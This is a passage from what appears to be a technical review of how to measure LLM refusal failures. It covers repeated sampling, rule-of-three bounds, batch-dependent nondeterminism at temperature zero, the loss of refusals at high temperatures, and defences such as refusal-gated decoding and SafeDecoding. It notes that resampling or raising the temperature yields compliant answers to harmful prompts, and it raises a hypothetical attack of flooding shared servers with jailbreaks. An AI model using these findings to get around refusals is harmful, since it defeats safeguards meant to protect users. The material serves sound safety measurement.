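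If Gemma's 9,000 answers at T = 0 were independent, the standard error of its 19.5% failure rate would be 0.4 percentage points. If every answer to a given prompt gets the same label, the 9,000 answers carry only as much information as 90, so the standard error is 4.2 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 28%. In that extreme case, the harmful-only rates correspond to about five failing prompts for Gemma and one for GPT-OSS, so the ratio of 4.25 would be based on about six failing prompts.

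Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a test where a single token decides the result, greedy decoding turns a 40% chance of failure into 0% and a 60% chance into 100%. Every repeat then gives the same result, but the repeats no longer show how the model behaves at the temperature people use.

Broadwater's schedule thus uses the most repeats at the lowest temperatures, where they are likely to reveal the least. The stated reason is that failures appear more readily at higher temperatures, so fewer samples are needed there. But according to the conference version, estimates also settle more slowly at higher temperatures and need more samples.

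The number of repeats also cannot explain the gap Broadwater found between tests with three repeats and tests with 100. On a scale where a safe answer scores 1, a non-refusal 0.5 and any other failure 0, three repeats at T = 0 gave Gemma 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989. The label rates from 100 repeats imply scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. The models, prompts and temperature were the same, and more samples make an average more precise without systematically lowering it. Something else must have differed, such as the scoring or how the models were run.

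The follow-up used all 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts at T = 0.2, where nearly every repeat produced different text. The table shows what extra repeats reveal by comparing five answers per prompt with a separate run of 150.

| Model | Failure rate, 5 answers | Failure rate, 150 answers | Prompts with a failure, 5 answers | Prompts with a failure, 150 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.50% | 7.54% | 771 | 1,554 |
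| Gemma 3N E4B | 0.63% | 0.63% | 84 | 290 |

The average failure rate hardly moved, while the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen 2.5 and more than tripled for Gemma.

### From a failure rate to expected failures

To estimate how many failures a deployed model will produce, Broadwater multiplies the number of queries, Q, by the failure rate:

expected failures = Q × p

The test prompts are mostly requests a model should refuse. Under the broadest definition, 100,000 queries like them would give about 19,500 failures for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. If only one query in a thousand were like them, Gemma would be expected to produce about 20 such failures.

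Failure rates also depend on the operating conditions. Gemma's rate was 0.63% in the follow-up, compared with 19.5% in the main comparison, although both figures count harmful answers and non-refusals. The prompts and temperature differed, and the follow-up appears to have used a system prompt (a standing instruction from the operator) that told the model to refuse harmful requests. On the StrongREJECT questions, that instruction alone cut Qwen 2.5's failure rate from 6.2% to 0.6%.

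The formula for the expected number of failures does not require independent answers, although Broadwater presents it as assuming them. It requires only that p be the average failure rate over the queries the model will actually receive. Independence determines how far the actual count may differ from the expected one. With independent answers and a failure rate of 19.5%, the count for 100,000 queries would usually fall within about 250 of 19,500. If all the queries repeated one randomly chosen prompt under greedy decoding, the count could be close to zero or close to 100,000, even though the expected number would be the same.

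### How much risk a clean record leaves

A prompt that never fails in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. The 95% upper limit on that rate is the value of p at which a clean record in N independent tries would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is approximately

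p ≈ 3 / N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

| Tries without a failure | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
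| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

One hundred answers without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. *Detecting a single event* (Bland, 2013) uses a stricter limit of about 3.7/N, where N is the number of answers, because it sets the chance of seeing no failures at 2.5%, as in a two-sided confidence interval.

Pooling prompts gives a smaller upper limit, but it applies to the average failure rate, not to each prompt's. If each of the 90 prompts had no failures in 100 independent answers, the upper limit on their average failure rate would be 3/9,000, or about 0.03%. One prompt could still fail 3% of the time if the other 89 never failed, since the average would be the same. The limit also doesn't cover prompts outside the test, whose failure rates would have to be forecast.

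The rule also requires independent tries, so it does not apply to 100 nearly identical greedy answers. At T = 0.8, where the answers vary, a prompt with no failures in Broadwater's 20 repeats could still have a failure rate of almost 14%. Showing that a prompt fails less than once in 10,000 tries would take about 30,000 answers without a failure. Broadwater put the cost of 50 answers to each of 225 prompts at about $0.95 per model, including the judge. At that price, 30,000 answers to one prompt would cost about $2.50.

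## Refusals that change at temperature zero because of batching

Repeated answers can differ even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues note in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* that users of hosted models commonly see answers vary under settings they expect to be deterministic. Much of this variation comes from rounding errors in the model's scores, and these errors depend on how many other requests the server is processing.

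### How other requests change the scores

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the format drops the remaining 3.4. Any addition can be rounded this way, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an example from Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

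A model's scores come from many long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits across parallel cores. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, it gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines therefore rejects the common explanation that the scores vary because the cores may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

A server processes requests together in batches to save time, and the batch size varies with how busy the server is. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up a sum differently depending on the batch size. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits a single request's sum across several cores and combines the partial sums. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the result seems to them to vary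 at random.

### Only near-ties can change

The rounding differences are small, so they can change the chosen token only when the top two scores nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen2.5 model on the same texts both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and at each of those steps the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. If those two tokens held all the probability, a gap of 0.05 would mean about 51% for one and 49% for the other. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

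The number format determines how close a near-tie must be for the top token to change. That test used float16, a 16-bit format. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format that is common in deployed systems, keeps fewer digits, and its rounding steps were eight times larger. When the researchers compared formats on 32,640 steps, the top token changed at 320 steps in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in the 32-bit format. In a separate bfloat16 test of four fine-tuned versions of a small model on math questions, the median gap where the top token changed was 0.125 and the largest was 0.875, or about 71% against 29%. Errors this size are far too small to change a refusal that leads by 4, as in the worked example earlier.

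*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on math and coding problems. Batching changed the token at 0.3 to 1.3% of steps, counting only steps before the two texts diverged. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on one set of math problems was 0.48%. At that rate, 38% of 100-token answers would change somewhere, but only 2.4% would change within the first five tokens, where a model usually commits to refusing. The figure for refusals is probably even lower, because the tokens in a stock opening such as "I cannot" are rarely nearly tied with alternatives.

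### How often safety labels change

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) brought together four linked studies of this effect on refusals. Kadadekar used greedy decoding throughout and compared a model's answers to the same prompt under different batch conditions. The first study covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batches of up to 32 requests. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons, while capability labels, which record whether the model answered ordinary test questions correctly, changed in 0.14%.

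Automated scoring software assigned these labels. A single reviewer checked 63 candidate changes by hand and found that only 17 were genuine. The rest were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as compliance. This correction lowers the safety rate to about 0.16%. Kadadekar gives no corrected rate for capability, but the uncorrected rate was 0.14%, so the first study offers little evidence that batching affects safety more than capability.

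Many of the changes did not involve refusals. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), which describes the first study in more detail, reports that the safety prompts included tests of social bias and truthfulness, which produced 32 of the 49 changes in an early count. Another 12 came from jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a refusal, and five came from the plain harmful requests in AdvBench. All five AdvBench changes were scoring errors, because the software searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and the model had written a curly one.

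A smaller second run focused on prompts that had been unstable or close to the boundary between labels. The safety rate rose to 1.68%, but AdvBench again produced no changes, this time in 390 comparisons. Batching therefore seems to affect ambiguous prompts much more than plainly harmful ones.

### Differences between models

The second study extended the comparison to 15 models, each with 468 safety prompts at five batch sizes. It found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels: the rates were 0.75% and 0.80%. The method of safety training did not predict which models were fragile either. The best predictor was general output instability, the share of a model's answers whose text changed at all, which had a correlation of 0.909 with the rate of safety changes. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), the detailed account of this study,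 gives these examples:

| Model | Answers with any change in text | Safety labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 42.9% | 2.39% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.0% | 1.11% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 6.4% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B (supervised fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 0.17% |

Some of this correlation is inevitable, because the scoring software can change its label only if the text changes. Scoring errors probably strengthen it, since the software may mislabel a refusal each time the wording changes. This study had no manual review. If the same proportion of its changes were false as in the first study, the average safety rate would be about 0.2% instead of 0.75%.

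Larger models changed less often. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell steadily from 0.98% with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.30% with 14 billion. Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models.

Across the 15 models, 159 changes were from compliance to refusal and 81 were from refusal to compliance. Banterhearts Research Lab reports odds of about one in a million that an imbalance this large would arise by chance. But that calculation treats every change as independent, even though a prompt whose answer changes at all five batch sizes is counted five times. In the first study, after the apostrophe correction, more changes were towards less safe answers (26) than towards safer ones (18). Rounding errors don't inherently push answers towards refusal, so the direction probably depends on which models and prompts are near a tie between complying and refusing.

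### Whether the other requests matter

If the content of a batch affected refusals, an attacker could flood a shared server with jailbreak prompts to weaken the refusals that other users receive. Kadadekar's third study tested whether batch content has this effect on three small models. Each model answered each safety prompt on its own and in a batch with seven other requests. Those seven were harmless requests, jailbreak prompts, a mixture of the two, or requests that models usually refuse.

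Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) reports no significant overall effect, and no model's refusal rate moved by more than 1.06 percentage points. However, the study's stated detection limit is 4.7 points, several times the rates of change in the first two studies. That limit is somewhat pessimistic because it treats the conditions as separate groups of prompts, when the same prompts appeared in each. A more serious weakness is that the study could confirm that the intended requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of the cases it checked. If many of the others ran alone, any real effect would have looked smaller than it was.

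Across the three conditions (harmless, jailbreak and mixed neighbors), 28 of the 31 changes were towards less safe answers. The proportion was almost the same with harmless neighbors (8 of 9) as with jailbreaks (9 of 10), so these results don't suggest that the neighbors' content matters. That fits the mechanism, in which the size and shape of the batch affect a kernel's calculations but the meaning of the text does not. The same prompts appeared in all three conditions, so the 31 changes may come from far fewer than 31 prompts.

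### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is batch-invariant if a given input produces the same output, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. The definition in *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) also requires the output to be the same wherever the input sits in the batch. Thinking Machines built such kernels by fixing the order of addition. For example, the model's attention step may have to combine 1,000 entries from earlier text. An ordinary kernel might divide them into four equal pieces when the server is quiet and fewer when it is busy. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256, with a shorter one at the end.

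With ordinary kernels, the 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman first diverged at his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Kadadekar's fourth study tested the same remedy on safety labels. It reran 55 cases in which the first study had recorded a change, using one type of GPU. Under standard vLLM, the text changed in 25 cases and the label in 22. With vLLM's batch-invariant setting on, neither changed in any of the 55. This is strong evidence that batching caused the 22 label changes, though only for three small models on one version of the software. The other 30 cases gave identical text even under standard vLLM, so a prompt that is unstable on one setup may be stable on another.

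Batch invariance slows inference. A workload that took Thinking Machines 26 seconds with the default kernels took 42 seconds with batch-invariant ones. A single request for a repeatable answer can also slow down everyone else in the batch. In one *LLM-42* (2026) test, adding such a request to ten others cut the server's output by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Chu and colleagues reduce the slowdown by rechecking only near-ties. Rechecking 18.56% of steps made every tested Llama-3.1-8B answer repeatable, but a reasoning model needed checks at 49.5% of steps.

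Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train a small model to produce fewer near-ties instead. This reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy on math questions by 2.9 percentage points. Training cannot guarantee repeatable answers, because some near-ties remain and the rounding errors stay the same size.

### How much batching explains, and what temperature zero guarantees

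Batching appears to explain only a small part of the inconsistency in refusals. Larsen and Banterhearts Research Lab both tested Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen found mixed labels at T = 0 for 9.2% of prompts, though judge errors may account for more than half of those. Banterhearts Research Lab found changes in 0.47% of comparisons. Even if each change affected a different prompt, only about 2.4% of prompts would have changed over five batch sizes. The two studies used different prompts and labels, so the comparison is rough.

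At higher temperatures, a user who repeats a prompt would see much more variation from random sampling than from batching. In the worked example, the complying option has a 1.8% probability at T = 1. The largest shift that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in their first float16 test, 0.086, would raise it to only about 2.0%.

At temperature zero, the model therefore always takes the top-scoring token, but which token scores highest can still change between runs. Repeatable text also requires batch-invariant kernels or an equivalent check, and unchanged hardware and software. Both vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, offer a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's mode builds on the Thinking Machines kernels. Users of hosted models usually cannot choose the kernels.

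A repeatability test run under one setting can also miss differences that appear under another. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching did not affect one model's scores when the text was 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens and a batch size of eight, more than half of the steps showed a difference. New kernels can also reintroduce the problem. Bao and colleagues checked 83 kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 were not batch-invariant.

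Even a perfectly repeatable refusal may have only a narrow lead over compliance, which greedy decoding hides.

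## High temperatures, and a decoding method that keeps refusals

When a refusal is only slightly more likely than compliance, raising the temperature can make the model comply. People still raise it to get more varied stories, or to generate many different attempts at a problem and compare them. Howard and colleagues measured how many of a model's greedy refusals remain at temperatures up to 2, and designed a decoding method that keeps those refusals without changing how the model samples its other answers.

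### How truncation keeps high-temperature text coherent

At high temperatures, thousands of unsuitable tokens can together have most of the probability. Top-p includes many of them to reach its probability threshold, while min-p excludes more. Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school math problems with Mistral 7B. At T = 1, accuracy was similar, at 27.7% with top-p and 30.9% with min-p. It fell to 0.7% and 18.4% at T = 1.5, and to 0% and 6.2% at T = 2.

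Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, proposed a cutoff that needs no setting. It keeps every token whose probability, after temperature, is at least

Σ_v P(v)²

This sum is the chance that two independent draws would give the same token, so it is high when one token dominates. In the earlier rainbow example, "light" has a probability of 34.4% at T = 3 and "sunlight" has 8.1%. The squares add up to about 0.13, so p-less keeps only "light", while min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps both. In a test on 100 creative-writing prompts, a judge model compared Llama-2-7B's stories with ones sampled at T = 1 without truncation. At T = 2, p-less won 65.6% of the comparisons, min-p 48.9% and top-p none.

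Text that stays coherent at a high temperature is not necessarily better text. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzed the human ratings used to support min-p and found that min-p's advantage appeared mainly in conditions where every method scored lower than in other conditions.

### Seven models at three temperatures

Howard and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, three Gemma 4 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts were 2,000 plainly worded requests from WildJailbreak, 450 prompts from XSTest and 200 from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics. By the benchmarks' labels, a model should refuse 1,300 of the 2,650 prompts and answer the other 1,350.

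Each model answered every prompt once with greedy decoding and ten times, with different seeds, at each of three temperatures (1, 1.5 and 2). Answers were cut off at 128 tokens, and reasoning was turned off in the models that offer it. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether an answer was a refusal. A separate detector flagged gibberish, which counted as neither a refusal nor a coherent non-refusal.

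Only Llama used p-less. When it ran with its default top-p of 0.9, the detector had flagged 70.5% of its answers as gibberish at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. The other six models kept their default settings, which combine top-p with a top-k of 20 or 64. Top-k limits the number of candidate tokens, which probably explains why their text stayed mostly coherent.

### How many refusals survive

At T = 2, a single sampled answer was still a refusal for an average of 91.9% of the prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. The rate ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8 on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma 4 12B on JailbreakBench. Gibberish accounts for some of the lost refusals, particularly for Qwen3.8, where it reached 7.2% of answers in one group of WildJailbreak prompts.

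The risk is larger for a user who can try again. This table gives the share of greedily refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples:

| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
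| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The average rises from 11% at T = 1 to 23% at T = 2, so nearly half of the T = 2 figure is already present at an ordinary temperature. Llama's low figures may be due more to p-less than to its safety training. When only two options matter, the p-less cutoff is never below 50%, so p-less always removes the less likely one. In the earlier worked example, this would make compliance impossible at every temperature.

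The risk is also concentrated in a minority of prompts. Qwen2.5 refused 1,019 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 6.2% of its samples for them at T = 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 47% would give at least one non-refusal in ten tries, but the table shows 25% for a nearly identical set. The affected prompts, those with at least one non-refusal, averaged about 2.5 in ten tries at both T = 1 and T = 2. A higher temperature therefore mostly increased the number of affected prompts, as in Larsen's study.

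These non-refusals are not necessarily harmful. The benchmark labels imply that about 11% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding were harmless, so answering them corrects a mistake. A non-refusal of a harmful prompt may also contain nothing dangerous. For 31 prompts where the greedy answer opened as if complying and then declined, 310 samples at T = 2 included 104 coherent non-refusals, but the judges rated only 31 of the 310 samples harmful. These prompts are too few and too unusual to give a general rate.

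The judges' mistakes may also exaggerate how many refusals higher temperatures remove. In the check against human labels described earlier, people disagreed with the panel on five of the 25 answers it had called refusals, so some of the "greedy refusals" may have been borderline answers from the start.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) supports the general trend with a separate test, which varied temperature, top-p and top-k on two safety-trained reasoning models. Temperature had the largest effect, and the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose sharply above T = 0.8.

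### Refusals change form before they disappear

Howard and colleagues also sorted Qwen2.5's answers to the 1,019 harmful prompts into four groups by how they refused. Answers in the first group open with standard phrases like "I'm sorry, but I can't", and those in the second with softer ones like "I'm here to" and "I must emphasize". Answers in the third group acknowledge the request before declining it, and the fourth group contains refusals that only the judges recognized.

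| Answer | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Softer opening | 12.9% | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Acknowledges, then declines | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Recognized only by the judges | 6.5% | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Coherent, but not a refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Gibberish or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Refusals of all kinds fell only from 95.6% to 92.5% between T = 1 and T = 2, while standard openings fell by 25 percentage points. A study that detects refusals by matching stock phrases would wrongly count most of this change in wording as a loss of safety. The true loss could still be somewhat larger than three points, because refusals in the fastest-growing group are identified only by the judges, which sometimes label non-refusals as refusals.

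### What happens inside the model

Temperature affects only how tokens are sampled, so the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt are the same at every setting. Howard and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict from those activations whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, was 0.992 to 0.996 across the seven models. These figures are probably slightly too high, because they also used the same 500 prompts to choose which layer of the model to read.

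The words of the refusal appear later in the calculation. For 17 of Qwen2.5's refusals, the researchers converted the activations at each of the model's 28 layers into token predictions. "Sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23. This does not show which layers determine whether the model refuses.

At T = 2, 43% of Qwen2.5's samples leave the greedy opening within four tokens. To see what changes in these samples, the researchers tracked two internal features that tend to be active during refusals. The later feature was active at 56% of the first four positions when a sample repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26% when it used a different known refusal opening. The difference could mean a weaker tendency to refuse, but the feature also responds to refusal-style wording, so an unusual phrase might lower its activity without making compliance more likely.

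### Refusal-gated decoding

The greedy answer usually shows within a few tokens whether the model will refuse, so a program can check for a refusal before sampling. Howard and colleagues call their method refusal-gated decoding. It needs a list of known refusal openings, made up of standard phrases and 2 to 20 additions for each model. To find the additions, they generated answers to separate prompts and kept only openings that led to a refusal at least 98% of the time.

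For each new prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt and stores the intermediate results, so that it need not process the prompt again.
2. It starts a greedy answer, called the probe. After each of the first three tokens, the program checks whether the text matches the start of a known refusal opening or already contains a complete one. "I" passes because it could become "I cannot".
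3. At the first mismatch, the program discards the probe, returns to the stored prompt and samples an answer at the chosen temperature.
4. If all three tokens pass, greedy decoding continues. The program returns the completed greedy answer if it still matches a known refusal, and otherwise discards it and samples.

For every prompt that the program does not treat as a refusal, it discards the probe's greedy tokens and starts again from the prompt, which gives exactly the distribution of ordinary sampling. If it kept those tokens and sampled only the rest, every answer would begin with the model's most likely words.

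The check is short because answers to harmless requests rarely start like refusals. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 95% as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless ones, the most likely first token was "Here", at 26%. In Howard and colleagues' tests, prompts that the model did not refuse needed 1.4 to 3.1 extra tokens on average, depending on the model. Their median response time rose by 2.2 to 4.3%, whereas generating a full greedy answer first nearly doubled it.

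At T = 2, the method preserved 98.3% of refusals from greedy decoding, compared with 91.9% under ordinary sampling. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%.

Most of the remaining failures start with refusals that the list does not recognize. The program missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals and 2.5% of Llama's. When it missed one, the sampled answer was usually still a refusal, so Qwen2.5's final loss of refusals was 4.3%. Of 715 missed refusals across the seven models, 37% opened by deflecting, for example with sympathy or a statement of the assistant's purpose, 26% opened by challenging the request, and 25% were explicit refusals in wording the list did not include. Another 4% opened as if complying and declined later. In 23 cases the probe opened differently from the original greedy answer, which can happen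 because greedy decoding in vLLM is not perfectly repeatable.

A variant uses the linear classifier to skip the probe when the model's activations give a clear prediction. It increased response time by at most 0.5% and preserved a similar share of refusals. For six of the seven models, however, the researchers computed the activations in advance and did not count that time. They did count it for Llama, where response time increased by 0.2%.

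### Prompt classifiers as gates

An operator could instead use a classifier to decide which prompts need protection. Howard and colleagues tested three, using greedy decoding for flagged prompts and sampling the rest as usual. Llama Guard 4 is a separate model that labels prompts safe or unsafe. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes another separate model, with 3 billion parameters, which answers a yes-or-no question about the text and flags the prompt if the token "yes" is more probable than "no". *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third, the truncated polynomial classifier (TPC). It computes a linear score from the chat model's own activations, then adds terms for combinations of activations.

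The ranges below cover the seven models. "Diverted" means the gate sent a prompt to greedy decoding even though the model's greedy answer was not a refusal.

| Gate | Refusals preserved, JailbreakBench, T = 2 | Diverted, JailbreakBench | Diverted, WildJailbreak | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1–97.9% | none | none | none |
| Llama Guard 4 | 93.3–98.5% | 6–14% | 3–7% | 4.5–18.7% |
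| Shieldstral | 98.5–99.9% | 40–53% | 8–19% | 1.1–3.1% |
| TPC | 98.4–100% | 61–77% | 11–21% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 98.1–100% | 0–1% | 0–2% | 2.2–4.3% |

Shieldstral and TPC protected about as many refusals as refusal-gated decoding and usually added less delay, although Shieldstral and Llama Guard each needed a second GPU. Their disadvantage is that a diverted prompt gets the same greedy answer every time, so the user loses the variety that a high temperature should provide.

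JailbreakBench is an unusually hard test for these classifiers because its harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that a Llama Guard model flagged only 1.8% of 1,805 harmless prompts from two other benchmarks. The design of the comparison also favors refusal-gated decoding, because it measures agreement with the model's own greedy decision. The classifiers are meant to detect harmful requests whether or not the model would refuse them, so they may be right to flag a prompt that the model answers under greedy decoding.

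### SafeDecoding changes the distribution itself

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, took a different approach, designed to resist jailbreaks. They fine-tune a copy of the model on refusals to 36 harmful requests and use this "expert" to adjust the first few tokens of every answer. For tokens that rank highly in both models, the new weight is

P_original + α × (P_expert − P_original)

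The program then rescales the weights so they add up to one. With α = 3, the setting Howard and colleagues used, a token's final probability can move well past the one the expert gives it. Suppose the original model gives a refusing token 20% and a complying token 80%, while the expert gives them 40% and 60%. The refusing token's new weight is 0.2 + 3 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.8, so its probability rises to 80%.

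Howard and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B at T = 2:

| | SafeDecoding | Refusal-gated decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, WildJailbreak | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 70.9% | 91.9% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| Harmless prompts answered, JailbreakBench | 33.9% | 86.4% |

SafeDecoding can produce a refusal where greedy decoding would comply, which explains its lead on harmful prompts. It also greatly increases over-refusal. The test was not ideal because the available expert model was built for Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Xu and colleagues reported that SafeDecoding did not reduce helpfulness.

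In other tests, SafeDecoding's drawbacks varied by model. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), it raised the error rate on XSTest from 14.0% to 25.0% for Vicuna and from 13.6% to 22.0% for Qwen3, but lowered it slightly for Llama 3. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) reports that SafeDecoding cut the average quality score for answers from 4.11 to 3.56 out of 5. On Gemma-2-9B, the method often ended the answer before producing any meaningful text.

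### Mistaken refusals and missed ones

Refusal-gated decoding keeps the model's greedy policy, including its errors. Gemma 4 E4B answered 76.6% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts under ordinary sampling at T = 2, but 68.5% with the gate, because ordinary sampling sometimes overturned a mistaken refusal. Across all models and benchmarks, the share of harmless prompts answered was 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points lower with the gate.

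The gate also doesn't help with harmful prompts that the model already answers under greedy decoding. Llama refused 73.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts under greedy decoding, 71.9% under ordinary sampling at T = 2, and 75.7% with the gate. About a quarter were not refused in each case. Howard and colleagues leave those prompts to better safety training or a separate moderation system.

Reasoning models would need a different probe, because the first three tokens of their working may reveal little about whether they will refuse.

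If the gate detects a refusal, resubmitting the same prompt gives the same refusal, apart from rare changes caused by rounding. A reworded prompt starts a new probe, and the model's greedy decision may differ.

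## Ten thousand answers per question, and the effect of rewording

Measuring compliance probabilities far below 1% takes thousands of answers per prompt. For a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions. They also developed a way to estimate small probabilities from fewer samples, and used it to test how much rewording a question changes the probability.

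### Greedy answers and 10,000 samples

The questions are the StrongREJECT set, which covers six areas, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote roughly 70% of the questions and took the rest from earlier collections. They kept only questions that the major developers' latest models refused at the time.

Angell and colleagues asked the questions without any jailbreak. Five open-weight models answered each question once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at T = 1, which gave more than three million sampled answers per model. The answers were scored by a small model that Souly and colleagues had trained to rate how much an answer helps the person asking. One answer that scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful, warned that the act was illegal and then outlined the general steps.

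| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The shares in the last column are 6 to 60 times those for greedy decoding. The largest multiple, for Olmo-3-7B, is based on a single question that got a harmful answer under greedy decoding.

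The last column counts the questions that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so it doesn't measure how often the model complies. A question with a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer per sample has a 63% chance of being counted. By the rule of three, questions that never produced a harmful answer could still have a probability of up to about 0.03% per sample.

These counts also depend on the operator's settings, such as the system prompt. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, one system prompt cut Qwen 2.5's failure rate on the same questions to about a tenth.

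### Why more samples can reverse a ranking

With few samples per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 samples, the order reversed. This can happen when one model is very likely to comply with a few questions and the other has a small chance of complying with many.

Suppose model A complies 20% of the time on 5% of the questions, and model B complies 0.01% of the time on half of them. Neither ever complies with the rest. The table shows the expected share of questions with at least one compliant answer.

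| Answers per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 31.6% |

Model A complies 200 times as often on average, so it is riskier if each person asks once. But if a determined user can ask thousands of times, Model B is riskier because it will eventually answer far more of the questions.

### Importance sampling

Direct sampling is inefficient when harmful answers are rare. If a model complies with a request 0.01% of the time, 500 samples have a 4.9% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling draws answers from a different distribution, the proposal, in which harmful answers are more common, and then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues use a less safe variant of the model under test (the target) as the proposal. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language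 Models* (2024) had already applied importance sampling to small language models, but to estimate how often random inputs trigger a rare output, not how often a single input does.

For k answers x_1 to x_k drawn from the proposal, the estimated compliance probability is

(1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) × P_target(x_i) / P_proposal(x_i)

The judge sets h to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The ratio is the answer's weight, which anyone with both models can compute from their token probabilities.

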